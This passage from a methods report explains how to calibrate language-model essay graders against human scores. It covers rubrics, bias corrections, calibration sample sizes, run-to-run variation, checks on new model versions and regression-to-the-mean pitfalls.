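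A detailed rubric can reduce compression before any correction. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had four language models score AI-written diabetes treatment advice from 0 to 100. Without a rubric, average scores on all seven questions fell between 74 and 78. With a rubric written for each patient, the middle half of the scores covered a range 1.68 to 3.67 times as wide. The gap between advice written with reference documents and advice written without them also grew, which suggests the extra spread wasn't just noise. But the share of scores at or above 80 fell from 41–52% to 11–34%, so a developer who adds a rubric has to set the pass mark again.

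### What calibration fixed

Sunkavalli then tested whether human-scored calibration essays could correct the models. The pass mark was 600 out of 1,000, and Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper models, was the test case. These are shares of all essays, with the human score as the reference and 100 calibration essays:

| Correction | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
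| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Average difference | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Straight line | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Matching percentiles | 14% | 14% | 28% |

Adding the average difference to Nova Lite's scores cut wrongful failures from 56% to 10%. It also raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, because making a harsh grader more lenient lets some unacceptable work pass. A developer who considers wrongful passes worse than wrongful failures could calibrate first and then raise the cut using the r / (r + 1) rule.

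Even after calibration, more than a quarter of the essays were on the wrong side of the pass mark. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models, even when calibrated, is fit to make pass/fail decisions alone. It isn't clear that the calibrated Nova Lite did better than passing every essay unread, which would be wrong only for essays that fail by the human score. Based on the figures in the table, that share is somewhere between 16% and 44%.

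When Lyu and Thompson calibrated model judges to predict the workers' average rating, the share of answers above the cut was still wrong by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Predictions of an average vary less than the ratings, so too few reach a cut above the average. Calibrating the probability of acceptance instead reduced the error in the overall share to at most 0.1 points, but a constant that ignored the judge did about as well. An accurate overall pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the right outputs are passing.

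Some of the remaining disagreement may be predictable. If a model judge gives long answers higher scores than people do, a correction can include length. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a small set of human ratings to build a statistical model that makes such corrections, and it brought six language-model judges closer to human ratings. This method can correct only for features that the developer thinks to include, so a judge that misreads an essay's argument will still give it the wrong score.

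### How many calibration essays are enough

With the simple correction, the models' typical error on new essays fell quickly and then levelled off.

| Calibration essays | Typical error on one essay | Uncertainty in the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 191 points | – |
| 10 | 167 points | 51 points |
| 30 | 162 points | 29 points |
| 100 | 160 points | 16 points |

The middle column comes from Sunkavalli's tests, and a simple formula explains it. After a perfect correction, a model's score would still differ from the human score by about d = 160 points on a typical essay. Estimating the correction from n essays has a standard error of d/√n, so the total error is

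d√(1 + 1/n).

This gives 168, 163 and 161 points for 10, 30 and 100 essays. Ten essays provide most of the benefit and 30 nearly all of it, because the remaining error comes from disagreements about individual essays, which no average correction can remove.

The last column matters more for a pass mark, because an error in the correction moves every essay's score in the same direction. With 30 calibration essays, the 95% margin of error is about 57 points, so a developer who wants a cut of 600 might be applying one anywhere from 543 to 657. With 100 essays, the margin is about 31 points. If the exact level of the standard matters, 100 is a better minimum than 30, even though the middle column is almost the same for both.

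The correction also applies only to the task that produced it. When the models gave the same essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, the severity of some models shifted by up to 0.79 human standard deviations, or about 140 points. Rewording the English instructions changed which models were most severe, but rewording the Portuguese ones mostly didn't.

### Why rerunning a model doesn't help much

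Averaging several scores from the same model reduces the random variation between runs. On the Brazilian essays, a single score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 43 points. Much of this variation came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points when Sunkavalli averaged three runs. If its runs varied as much as the average model's, averaging unlimited runs would reduce this only to 242. Removing its 189-point severity instead would reduce it to about 153. Averaging doesn't remove a model's bias, just as it doesn't remove a lenient human rater's, or any mistake the model repeats every time it reads a particular essay.

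### Catching a new model version

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models. Moving from the older model to the newer one changed average scores by +45, −133, −19, +125 and −71 points. The 133-point fall came from replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6. If a school made this switch between two rounds of grading, its students would appear to have become much worse writers.

A developer can check whether a new version scores differently by having it grade essays that the old version already graded. Because both versions grade the same essays, differences in essay quality don't affect the comparison. The score changes for individual essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 to 23 points. Twenty essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point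 shift needed about 100. Calibrating each version on 100 essays removed the 133-point drop on average, though any one calibration was typically off by 6.6 points.

The old version may no longer be available when the developer needs it, as Sunkavalli found when a provider withdrew one of the models. It is safer to grade the calibration essays with each version as soon as it comes into use, and to keep the scores.

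### What carries over to human raters

The same arithmetic applies to human raters, though the size of the problem may differ. The trained raters of the English essays were almost equally severe, but many people who rate AI outputs get much less training, as the wide differences between WMT's annotators suggest.

When a model gives all its sub-scores in one reply, a general impression of the essay influences each of them, which psychologists call halo. Asking for each sub-score separately roughly halved halo in the cheaper models. The human raters of the English essays showed at least as much halo as most of the models, so separate scoring may help people too, although Sunkavalli didn't test this. A developer with a separate pass mark for accuracy could therefore ask people to rate accuracy on its own.

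Other parts of the audit depend on cheap, repeatable grading. All 110,571 model calls cost about $460. People would need about 7,000 hours, at five minutes per essay, to produce the roughly 84,000 scores in the main analysis. A model has no memory of earlier calls unless the developer supplies them, so the developer can reuse the same 20 essays as a check indefinitely. Human raters may recognise the essays, and their severity can drift without a signal such as a new version number.

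Exam boards run a similar check on people. NAEP, the national school assessment in the United States, gives current scorers some responses that earlier scorers have already graded. But regression to the mean can make scorers seem to have changed when they haven't. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, show that the usual statistics can mislead when the old responses are sampled by their first scores. Weighting the responses back to their original proportions corrects the expected values of these statistics.

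A developer who chooses calibration items near the cut can make the same mistake. Suppose the average output has a human score of 500, the cut is 600, and quality explains 70% of the variance in single human scores. If the developer chooses items that one person scored at 600, their average quality is about 570. An accurate rater would score them an average of 30 points below their labels and look too severe. Correcting for this would make all of that rater's scores 30 points too high. To avoid this, the developer can use one person's score to select the items and the average of several other people's scores as their agreed standard.
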